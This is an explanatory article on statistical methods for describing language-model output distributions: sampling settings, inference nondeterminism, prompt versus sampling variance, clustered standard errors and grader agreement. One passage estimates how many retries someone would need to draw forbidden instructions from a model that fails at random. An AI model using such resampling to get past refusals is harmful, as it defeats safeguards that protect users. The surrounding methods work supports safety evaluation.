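# Describing the distribution of outputs from text-generating models: typical behaviour, diversity and tail cases

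## What an output distribution is and why one answer says little

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use each piece is chosen by a random draw, so sending the same request twice often produces two different answers. The *output distribution* of a model is the set of texts it could return to one request (the *prompt*), together with the probability of each text. Researchers describe output distributions to find out what a model typically writes, how much its answers vary, whether a new wording or a new model version really changes the outputs, and how likely some rare and possibly harmful answer is. Most of the tools are ordinary statistics, but the data are texts, which can't be averaged directly.

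Consider a request to invent a historical figure. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, asked a model for a short biography of a made-up person, with birth and death dates, a profession and a greatest contribution, and collected the answers from many runs. Most of the invented people bore the name Elara, and most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern. A single answer shows none of this. One biography of an Elara looks like a reasonable bit of invention, and its reader has no cause to suspect that the next run will probably produce another Elara. (The full name "Elara Voss", which many models return surprisingly often, appeared in no public record or published text before 2023, as Reif and colleagues note.)

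Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent five bare requests for a story (such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story") to four models, 1,000 times per request and model. Of the 20,000 stories, 13.1% had a character named Elara and 26.5% had one named Elias. Someone who reads one of these stories at random has roughly a one-in-eight chance of meeting Elara. Someone who reads two has less than a 2% chance of meeting her in both, which is about the least it would take to suspect a pattern. Someone who reads twenty has a 6% chance of missing her altogether. Names also repeat in stories written for other requests. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models in four languages and found that two characters drawn at random from a model's ordinary stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average.

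A single answer also doesn't show how concentrated the answers are, since it proves only that its own probability is above zero. For the blog post *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 (an older Anthropic model) to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each type of character. For a software developer, the answer was "Marcus Chen" all 100 times. For a travelling wizard, the most frequent answer, "Aldric Wayfarer", came up 18 times. Someone who asked once for each would have got two plausible names, with no way to know that the model almost always gives the same name for the developer but varies the name for the wizard.

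### How a model produces text

A model does not contain a list of possible answers. It works in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A random draw then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle starts over until the draw lands on a special end token. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this plain procedure the name *ancestral sampling*. The probability of a whole text $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed in light of everything before it:

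$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

That product shrinks fast. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, which is high, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. So even a very repetitive model will rarely return the same long answer word for word, and counting identical texts is mostly useless. One can instead count how often the texts share a feature, such as their length or the main character's name.

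Users and developers can reshape the probabilities before each draw. The best-known setting is *temperature*, a number $T$ that divides every logit $u$ before the conversion into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } l) = \frac{\exp(u_l / T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(u_j / T)}$$

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) present this formula alongside two ways of cutting off unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. *Top-p* (or *nucleus*) sampling, which they introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Greedy decoding* always takes the highest-scoring token, without sampling.

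Suppose the text so far is "The hero's name was" and the vocabulary holds three tokens, with logits of 2 for Elara, 1 for Elias and 0 for Mara. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so Elara's probability is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The results for the other settings are as follows.

| Setting | Elara | Elias | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
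| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k and top-p agree here only because the combined probability of Elara and Elias exceeds 0.9. At temperature 2 it is only 0.813, so top-p with the same $p$ would also keep Mara, while top-k with $k = 2$ would still drop it. Holtzman and colleagues claimed this advantage for top-p, which keeps more tokens where many continuations are reasonable and fewer where only one or two are.

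Truncation, which cuts off the least likely tokens at each step, was meant to improve the quality of the text. With GPT-2, a model from 2019, plain sampling drifted into gibberish because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. If the bad tokens together have a 2% chance at each step (an invented figure), a 200-token text has a 98% chance of containing at least one. Searching for the most probable text instead produced endless loops of the same phrase. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so these findings about quality shouldn't be applied to them, but the formulas are the same. Truncation also affects rare outputs. A token outside the cut has a probability of exactly zero, and so does every text that would need it at that point. A rate measured under top-p with $p = 0.9$ can therefore differ a good deal from the rate under plain sampling for the same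 model.

The greedy answer need not be the model's most probable answer or its "real" one, though people sometimes assume it is. If we extend the example by one token, Elara's most likely surname might have a probability of 0.3, while "Thorne" might follow Elias with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding would then return a full name starting with Elara, with a probability of 0.665 × 0.3 = 0.20. "Elias Thorne" is more probable, at 0.245 × 0.9 = 0.22, but greedy decoding will never return it because it picks Elara first.

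How much temperature changes the answers depends on the prompt. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested travel recommendations for six combinations of three airports and two traveller personas. The entropy of the answers (how evenly they spread over the options) rose with temperature in all six. But when Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept returning Zeus, and only the phrasing around the name varied. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities the model computes at each step, but an answer that starts out sufficiently more probable than the others remains the most likely.

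The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, which normally means greedy decoding because the temperature formula would divide by zero. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up its rounded numbers. This shifts the logits very slightly. Where two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then differ too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following an analysis by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation that users see at temperature zero to this effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through the model Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same output as the solo run, but the output from a batch of eight differed from token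 58 onwards. A test of one prompt shows that this can happen, but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of hardware and batch size across several models and tasks. Greedy outputs again differed between set-ups, though calculating in 32-bit numbers, which round less coarsely than the usual 16-bit ones, removed nearly all of the variation.

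### One prompt and a population of prompts

Everything so far concerns the output distribution of one prompt under one *condition*, meaning one combination of model version, prompt or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling settings and tools. A model in use receives many prompts, each with its own output distribution. The *prompt distribution* is the population of prompts that a statement about the model is meant to cover, such as all requests for a short story or everything customers type into a particular product.

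Two probabilities follow from this, and it is easy to mix them up. Let $B(o)$ equal 1 if output $o$ shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. The *per-prompt probability* is the chance that one sampled output to a fixed prompt $x$ shows the behaviour:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D(x)}\,[B(o)]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the output distribution for $x$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term "elicitation probability" for the same quantity. The *population rate* is the average of the per-prompt probabilities over the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

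$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[p(x)]$$

Suppose the behaviour is the answer "Marcus Chen". In Voss's counts, its estimated per-prompt probability is 1.00 for the software developer and 0.01 for "the protagonist", and the answer never came up for the other seven types of character. If all nine prompts are equally common, the population rate is 101 in 900, or about 11%. If 99% of users ask for a protagonist and 1% for a software developer, it is about 2%. The model and its nine output distributions are the same in both calculations, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the choice of prompt distribution. A reported rate is therefore close to meaningless unless the reader knows which prompts it covers.

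The same population rate can also describe different situations. A rate of 1% might mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, so any user who retries often enough will see it. Or it might mean that one prompt in a hundred always produces it and the rest never do. A tester who draws one output per prompt gets about the same count in both cases, so cannot tell them apart.

Published work on rare outputs differs on where the chance comes from. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) assumes greedy decoding, so each prompt has one fixed output, its probability of a given result is 0 or 1, and the only randomness is in which prompt arrives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often sampling alone yields a harmful answer. It argues that current safety tests vary the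 inputs but neglect sampling. Both papers estimate "the probability of a bad output", but their numbers are not comparable. Jones and colleagues combine the two approaches by drawing prompts from a population and measuring $p(x)$ for each one. Many prompts had probabilities above zero but below 0.01, including prompts that the model refuses on most tries. A tester who tried such a prompt once would almost certainly record it as safe, but a model in use answers enough requests for chances of that size to add up.

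### What practitioners look for

The main product of Reif and colleagues' work is a tool that displays many outputs at once. Before designing it, they interviewed thirteen researchers about how they deal with the randomness of language models. They recruited through existing contacts and participants (snowball sampling) and took only people with hands-on experience of evaluating model outputs. Ten were PhD students, two were research scientists in industry and one was a faculty member. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included a demonstration of an early prototype. They tested the tool in separate experiments.

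The participants agreed that a single output misleads. One of them, before programmatic access to the models existed, had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in the ChatGPT window, just to see the unusual answers. Another complained that any one output from model A could equally have come from model B, so that comparing one answer from each settles nothing. When they spoke about a distribution of texts, they cared about four things, each with a counterpart in ordinary statistics:

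- the average output, meaning what the model typically produces;
- the spread, once they had worked out which features mattered for their task;
- the points at which outputs diverge from one another;
- outliers, which are rare but matter out of proportion for reliability and safety.

The participants had no way to measure any of these. Reif and colleagues found no shared method among them and conclude that text has no agreed unit of variation. It is clear what it means for two heights or incomes to be far apart, but less clear for two stories. One participant got many different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether that counts as similar. Even short answers have this problem. When Voss asked for the name of a woman living in York, the 100 answers contained 15 different full names, all with the first name Eleanor. That output distribution is varied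 if one counts full names but has no variation if one counts first names, and statistical methods can't be used to decide which to count. In practice, most participants read a batch of outputs, often five to ten, and formed an impression.

The participants did not all want more variety. Several used models to generate synthetic data, such as a large set of invented film reviews, and for them uniform output was a serious failure. Those who chained several model calls together worried about variation, since one odd output early on can spoil every later step. These participants wanted the meaning and logic to stay consistent while style and phrasing remained free to vary, so a character-by-character comparison would report failures where they saw none. One participant had given up on the problem and set the temperature to zero, but conceded that the possible variation was obviously still there.

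Thirteen interviews, mostly with doctoral students reached through one another, can show that certain habits and worries exist, but they are a poor guide to how common those are. Reif and colleagues report that 61% of participants often start with automatic metrics when they evaluate prompts. That must be eight of the thirteen, and even in a random sample of that size, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 82%. The sample also includes almost no commercial developers, who may well work differently. The list of four aspects calls for some caution too, because the interviewers set out to learn how people think about a "distribution", and researchers prompted with that word will naturally think of averages and outliers. The finding that no standard unit of variation exists seems more reliable, because if the field had one, at least a few of thirteen people who evaluate model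 outputs in their research would very likely have mentioned it.

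## Choosing the prompts, the settings and the number of samples

A batch of outputs shows how a model behaves under one set of conditions, so the tester has to fix and record those conditions before sampling. They include the exact model version, since a provider can change the model without changing the product name. The system prompt, the temperature and truncation settings, the tools and the earlier turns of the conversation also change the output probabilities, as does *reasoning effort*, which is how much working a model writes out before it answers. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the request and 100 answers per version. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B listed about 30 ideas per answer, compared with about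 48 for the version without reasoning.

Testers can't always choose the sampling settings. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, planned to run 16 models on programming problems at temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.9, but they set only the temperature for the Claude models, and o4-mini accepted neither setting. Haase and colleagues left every model on its provider's defaults because those are the settings users get. The differences they found between models therefore include the effects of different defaults. The output of an agent (a model that calls tools in a loop) also depends on the software around the model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats a change to that software as a change of prompt.

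The tester also has to choose whether to count answers, turns, conversations or whole agent runs. If each turn had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 20-turn conversation would have about a 2% chance of containing a bad turn. But turns are rarely independent, because each becomes part of the prompt for the next, so the rate per conversation has to be measured on whole conversations. The order of averaging can also matter. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) drew eight responses to each of 200 prompts and calculated one rate for full responses and another for answers. Its rate for answers is an average of 200 per-prompt rates, which generally differs from the rate over all answers pooled, where prompts with more recorded answers count for more.

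### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of requests. The *even* model has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given prompt. The *patchy* model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never fails on the rest.

Retrying affects the even model and the patchy model very differently. A user who gets a failure from the even model and asks again will get a good answer 999 times out of 1,000, while a user of the patchy model will get the same failure every time. A product that detects failures and retries once would cut the even model's failure rate to one in a million but leave the patchy model's at 0.1%. Someone who wants the failure, for example to extract forbidden instructions, can use any prompt on the even model, with a 50% chance of success after 693 tries and a 95% chance after about 3,000. On the patchy model, retrying an ordinary prompt never works,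 but anyone who finds a bad prompt can use it every time and share it with others.

Two outputs per prompt are enough to tell these models apart. Over a million prompts, the even model would fail twice on about one prompt, while the patchy model would fail twice on about 1,000.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes two sets of test questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83% each. One set has word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. On the table questions, the models' results varied less across tries at the same question, but more from one question to the next, than on the logic questions. The table questions are therefore closer to the patchy case.

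### Dividing the outputs between prompts and repeats

A variance calculation makes the difference exact. Score each output 1 or 0 for the behaviour, as before. With a population rate of $R$, the variance of a single score on a randomly chosen prompt is $R(1-R)$, and it splits into two parts:

$$R(1-R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}_{B} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}_{W}$$

The *between-prompt variance* $B$ measures how much the per-prompt probabilities differ. The *within-prompt variance* $W$ is the variance that random sampling adds on a typical prompt. They sum to the left-hand side because $B = \mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] - R^2$ and $W = R - \mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]$. $B$ is zero for the even model, and $W$ is zero for the patchy model.

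Now draw $m$ prompts independently from the prompt distribution and sample $k$ outputs for each. The average of the $k$ scores for one prompt has variance $B + W/k$, since repeats average away the sampling noise but leave the prompt as easy or hard as it was. Averaging over $m$ prompts divides this by $m$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}$$

Consider an example with a budget of 1,000 outputs, where $B = 0.04$ and $W = 0.05$, values that fit a behaviour with a population rate of 10%. The *standard error* is the square root of the estimate's variance and gives the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

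| Design | $B/m$ | $W/(mk)$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 output each | 0.00004 | 0.00005 | 0.95 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 outputs each | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 2.1 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 outputs each | 0.004 | 0.00005 | 6.4 points |

The sampling term is the same in every row, so the whole loss comes from having fewer prompts. With 100 prompts, even unlimited repeats would only reduce the error to 2.0 points.

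Zhou and colleagues measured the two parts on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. These figures come from one set of problems at a fairly low temperature; in the invented example above, the interval could narrow by 33%. Messing reached a similar conclusion on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new wordings.

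How the variance splits between prompts and repeated samples also depends on the feature measured. In Haase and colleagues' data, the version of the request accounted for 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the version accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. All ten versions concerned the same plastic bottle, so these shares don't measure how much answers differ between tasks.

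A tester can estimate $B$ and $W$ from a pilot with at least two outputs per prompt. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of prompt $i$'s outputs that show the behaviour, then

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{k}{k-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad \hat B = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{\hat W}{k},$$

where $s^2(\hat p)$ is the ordinary sample variance of the shares. The subtraction is necessary because some of the spread in the observed shares is sampling noise. Zhou and colleagues found two or three runs sufficient for a pilot. One run is too few, as *Brittlebench* (2026) acknowledges about its own data. It ran each altered version of a question once, so its estimate of sensitivity to wording includes any random variation between runs and is only an upper bound.

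New prompts may also cost more than new outputs, for instance if an expert has to write each one. If a prompt costs $c_p$ and an output $c_g$, the best number of repeats for a fixed budget is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

With the values above and prompts that cost 20 times as much as outputs, that is five repeats.

Lowering the temperature reduces $W$ but can raise $B$ by as much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this to reduce noise unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. His example is a true/false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so $B$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. $W$ falls to zero and $B$ rises to 1/4, which leaves the total unchanged, and repeated sampling can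 no longer reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on a test of code reasoning. Most of the noise was within questions at temperature 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, with about the same total.

Many repeats are still the right choice for some purposes:

- **Describing one prompt.** $B$ plays no part here, and the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. Voss's count of 18 "Aldric Wayfarers" in 100 answers has a standard error of 3.8 points.
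- **Finding a given prompt's rare outputs.** An output with a probability of 1% has only a 10% chance of appearing in ten draws, and it takes 299 draws to reach 95%.
- **Reporting on a fixed set of prompts.** If the claim covers only these prompts, $B/m$ drops out and the variance is $W/(mk)$, so an extra repeat of every prompt helps directly.
- **Comparing two conditions on the same prompts.** Prompts that are hard in both conditions cancel out of the difference. Wang found that the remaining noise came mostly from sampling, which repeats do reduce.

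The advice on rare outputs reverses when the tester wants to find a failure anywhere. With 1,000 outputs, the tester has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure from the even model under any of the three designs in the table. For the patchy model, the chance is 63% with 1,000 prompts but 1% with ten.

### Outputs that come in groups

The formulas assume independent prompts. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests and has a model paraphrase each one ten times. The result is 1,000 different prompts but only 100 independent choices, and a standard error that treats them as 1,000 will usually be too small. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, long used in the social sciences. With $n$ scores $s_{i,c}$ in clusters $c$ and an overall mean $\bar s$, it is essentially

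$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations inside each cluster before squaring. Deviations with opposite signs partly cancel, so clustering adds little to the standard error. If a whole cluster scores high or low together, the deviations accumulate and the squared sum grows quickly. On tests of Anthropic models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the naive ones for DROP, where several questions share a passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into many languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. The DROP ratio means that its questions carry about as much information as a ninth of that number of independent questions.

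Repeated outputs for one prompt are also a cluster. If scores within a prompt have correlation $\rho = B/(B+W)$, pooling all the outputs understates the variance by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of outputs per prompt. In the worked example $\rho$ is 0.44, so the factor is 5 for ten repeats and 45 for a hundred. Multiplying the naive error of 0.95 points by the square roots of these factors, 2.2 and 6.7, gives the table's 2.1 and 6.4. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about the same 99 problems.

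Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a plain-language version of Miller's paper, advises clustering on whatever unit the tester drew at random. If the tester drew users from a log and took all their messages, the cluster is the user. A common alternative to the formula is the *bootstrap*, which redraws the data many times with replacement and measures how much the result varies. For clustered data, it must redraw whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) redraws questions together with all their paraphrases. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* keeps every model's responses to a prompt together, since the same prompts tend to be hard for different models.

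Later work also models the groups explicitly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model with random effects for questions and clusters. It reproduces Miller's two-model formulas as special cases and extends to many language models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use a related method that often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. None of these methods makes up for a very small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are unreliable below a few hundred data points. For a claim about new prompts, ten prompts with a hundred outputs each are much closer to ten data points than to a thousand.

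Repeats can also depend on each other in ways that no formula can correct afterwards. Ten names requested in a single reply are one sample of a list, because each name can depend on those before it. A fixed random seed can make every repeat identical. A provider may return a stored answer or change its servers during a test. Zhou and colleagues ran their models on different days over two weeks and acknowledge that their checks could not detect drift over time. It is safer to start a new conversation for each output and to alternate between the two conditions being compared, so that a change at the provider affects both.

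### Differences between runs at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, $W$ is not exactly zero and one output per prompt is not enough, mainly because other users' requests change the size of the batch and with it the order in which the server adds its rounded numbers. That order can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a server given the same batch of requests will repeat its result exactly. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the company sent one prompt 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After it replaced the server's routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

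There are other causes besides batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies *prefix caching*, sending each request alone to rule out any effect of other users. A server with this feature stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins the same way, so it processes fewer tokens at once and may round differently. The paper cites another study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) adds the number and type of graphics processors as causes. Messing, citing *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points at temperature zero. These figures are the largest found, and many set-ups will show much less variation.

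Making outputs exactly repeatable slows generation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its repeatable mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required repeatability slowed its whole batch, and throughput fell by 56%. Providers therefore have a reason not to offer repeatability by default. Setting a random seed does not guarantee it because, as *The Token Not Taken* explains, the seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

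Most descriptions of outputs don't need exact repeatability, because at ordinary temperatures random sampling usually has a much larger effect than small rounding differences. However, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding differences change the token probabilities themselves, which may affect results above temperature zero too. If two conditions run on different hardware or software, repeats won't average out that difference, so both should run on the same set-up where possible.

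### Where the prompts come from

A sample of any size describes only the population that its prompts represent. The easiest source of prompts is a benchmark, a published set of questions that anyone can rerun. Its results apply to other requests only if the benchmark is assumed to represent them. Keller and colleagues therefore distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, on the wider population of similar questions. That wider population is often imaginary. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 newest free problems on a website, which they admit is a complete list from one period and not a random sample from a larger population. Public questions can also end up in training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme announced in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from developers for this reason.

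Synthetic prompts, which a model writes on instruction, can cover situations that no log contains, such as requests to a product that has not launched. Their weakness is repetition, which may be what the tester is trying to measure. The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed had the same problem. A thousand synthetic customers may be twenty customers with small changes, in which case the tester should treat them as twenty clusters. Synthetic prompts are better for showing whether a behaviour can happen than for estimating how often it does, because nobody knows how often real users would send them.

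Public chat logs contain what real users typed, including misspellings, half-finished thoughts and long conversations. But they only cover people who used a particular service at a particular time and whose messages the publisher could release. They may contain few requests relevant to testing a medical product or a coding agent, and the model being tested may have been trained on them.

For claims about a product, the best source of prompts is the product's own traffic, because it is a sample from the distribution the claims are about. Usually only the operator has access to it, and privacy rules may limit even the operator's access. Past traffic also goes out of date when the product or its users change. Researchers at NIST argued in March 2026 that tests before release are valuable but that the need to monitor systems in use is growing. Operators can also replay recorded traffic through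 a new model before release, but a sample of 10,000 requests will probably contain no example of a request that occurs once in a million.

Testers can combine prompts from different sources if they measure each group separately and weight the results by each group's share of real use. Suppose half of a test set consists of hostile requests, on which a model fails 4% of the time, and half of ordinary ones, on which it fails 0.1% of the time. The unweighted average is 2.05%. If hostile requests make up 1% of real traffic, the estimate for the product is 0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%. This works only if the hostile requests in the test resemble those that users send, which testers can't check by running the same prompts more times.

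## Choosing the features to measure and checking the grader

One participant described to Reif and colleagues a set of stories about a boy called Joe and his dog Fido. The stories vary in plot, but the boy's name is always the same. Which feature matters depends on the task. An author collecting ideas for bedtime stories wants different plots and can easily change the names. A developer who uses the stories to train another model may worry more about the names, because the new model could learn to name boys Joe.

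A practical way to choose a feature is to ask which difference between two outputs would change someone's decision. Ready-made metrics often miss that difference. Another participant could have used a coherence score but wanted to know how to measure an empathetic reaction. The feature also needs the right level of detail. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding that one model uses the "|" character more often as too narrow to apply to many outputs, and the finding that it gives better answers as too vague to act on.

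### Kinds of feature

*Surface* features are computed directly from the text. A program counts the words in each output, or looks for an *n-gram* (a run of *n* consecutive words) and reports the share of outputs that contain it. These counts are exact, take very little computation and can reveal large differences. When Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a copy trained on risky financial advice, the original's answers averaged 496 tokens and the copy's averaged 68. But surface features don't capture meaning. If a program detects refusals by searching for "I can't help with that", it will wrongly count a story in which a shopkeeper says those words and miss any refusal worded differently.

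*Structural* features describe how an output is put together. To compare sentence templates, one can replace every name, date and profession with a label for its type and count how often the same pattern appears. Most of the Elara biographies would then share one pattern. To compare the order of points, one can label each paragraph with its role, such as "boy loses dog" or "boy finds dog", and compare the sequences. The result depends heavily on the labels, since coarse ones make most stories look alike and very fine ones make every story look unique. Structural features also don't capture content, so a glowing film review and a scathing one can have identical structures.

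*Semantic* features group outputs by meaning. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between two lists $a$ and $b$ is their cosine:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when their lists of numbers are proportional and is usually much lower for unrelated texts. A clustering program can then group similar outputs, and each output's cluster becomes its feature. Semantic entropy, a measure of variation, also starts from clusters of meaning. However, an embedding mixes topic, wording and tone in proportions that nobody chose, and two answers that differ only in the word "not" may have similar embeddings. By default, the tool from Reif and colleagues merges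 two pieces of text when their similarity exceeds 0.5, but users can change this threshold, which changes how many outputs are counted as different.

*Behavioural* features include refusal, false claims, tone and *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. A grader reads each output and applies a written definition. A false claim also has to be checked against a source, and sycophancy may only show when the tester asks the same question twice and changes the opinion the user expresses. Behavioural labels miss whatever the definition leaves out and contain the grader's mistakes.

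If a simple count captures the feature, it is usually better than a model grader. Kempf and colleagues measured how often a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables. A model grader found table use on 11.4% of prompts, while a search for table syntax found it in 13.9% of the answers. The two figures roughly agree, but the search is cheaper and anyone can check it.

### From a first reading to a fixed definition

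Measuring a feature such as refusal starts with reading a sample of outputs, preferably as plain text. Reif and colleagues compared their graph of merged outputs with a simple list. The graph helped people judge which of two sets was more varied. But people answered specific questions, such as which name appeared most often in 20 outputs, more accurately with the list, by about 6 percentage points for questions about one set and 10 points for comparisons of two.

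Some answers in the sample will be hard to label as refusals or non-refusals. For example, an answer might decline but then supply half of the information, or it might answer a harmless question that the user didn't ask. The draft definition should specify how to label such cases and include an example of each.

Two graders then label the same outputs separately, without knowing which model or condition produced them. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading if the feature is rare, because two people who answer "no" every time will agree perfectly. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

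$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of "yes" labels but assigned them at random. Suppose that, out of 100 outputs, both graders mark the same four as refusals, each marks three more that the other does not, and they agree that the remaining 90 aren't refusals. They agree on 94% of the outputs, so $p_o = 0.94$. Each said "yes" to 7%, so $p_e = 0.07^2 + 0.93^2 = 0.87$, and kappa is only 0.54. Kappa is less misleading than the 94% here, because the graders agreed on just four of the ten outputs that either of them called a refusal.

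How much agreement to require between graders depends on the purpose. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) drops a feature when two model graders have a kappa below 0.2. That threshold is enough to remove very vague features, but it is low for measuring how often a feature occurs. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because graders can make the same mistake, and two models trained on similar text may well do so.

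The graders discuss the outputs they disagreed on and revise the definition. They then need to measure agreement on new outputs, since they wrote the revision to fit the old ones. For a rare feature, a random sample of 100 may contain no examples, so it helps to add suspicious outputs from a keyword search. The kappa from such a sample applies only to that mixture of outputs.

Once the definition works, the graders freeze it and apply it to outputs they didn't use to draft it. A model grader's exact version and instructions must also stay fixed. Anyone who changes the definition after seeing the results can push the rate in the direction they hoped for, often without noticing. If a later change is unavoidable, the graders should relabel all the outputs in every condition.

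### Letting a model propose the features

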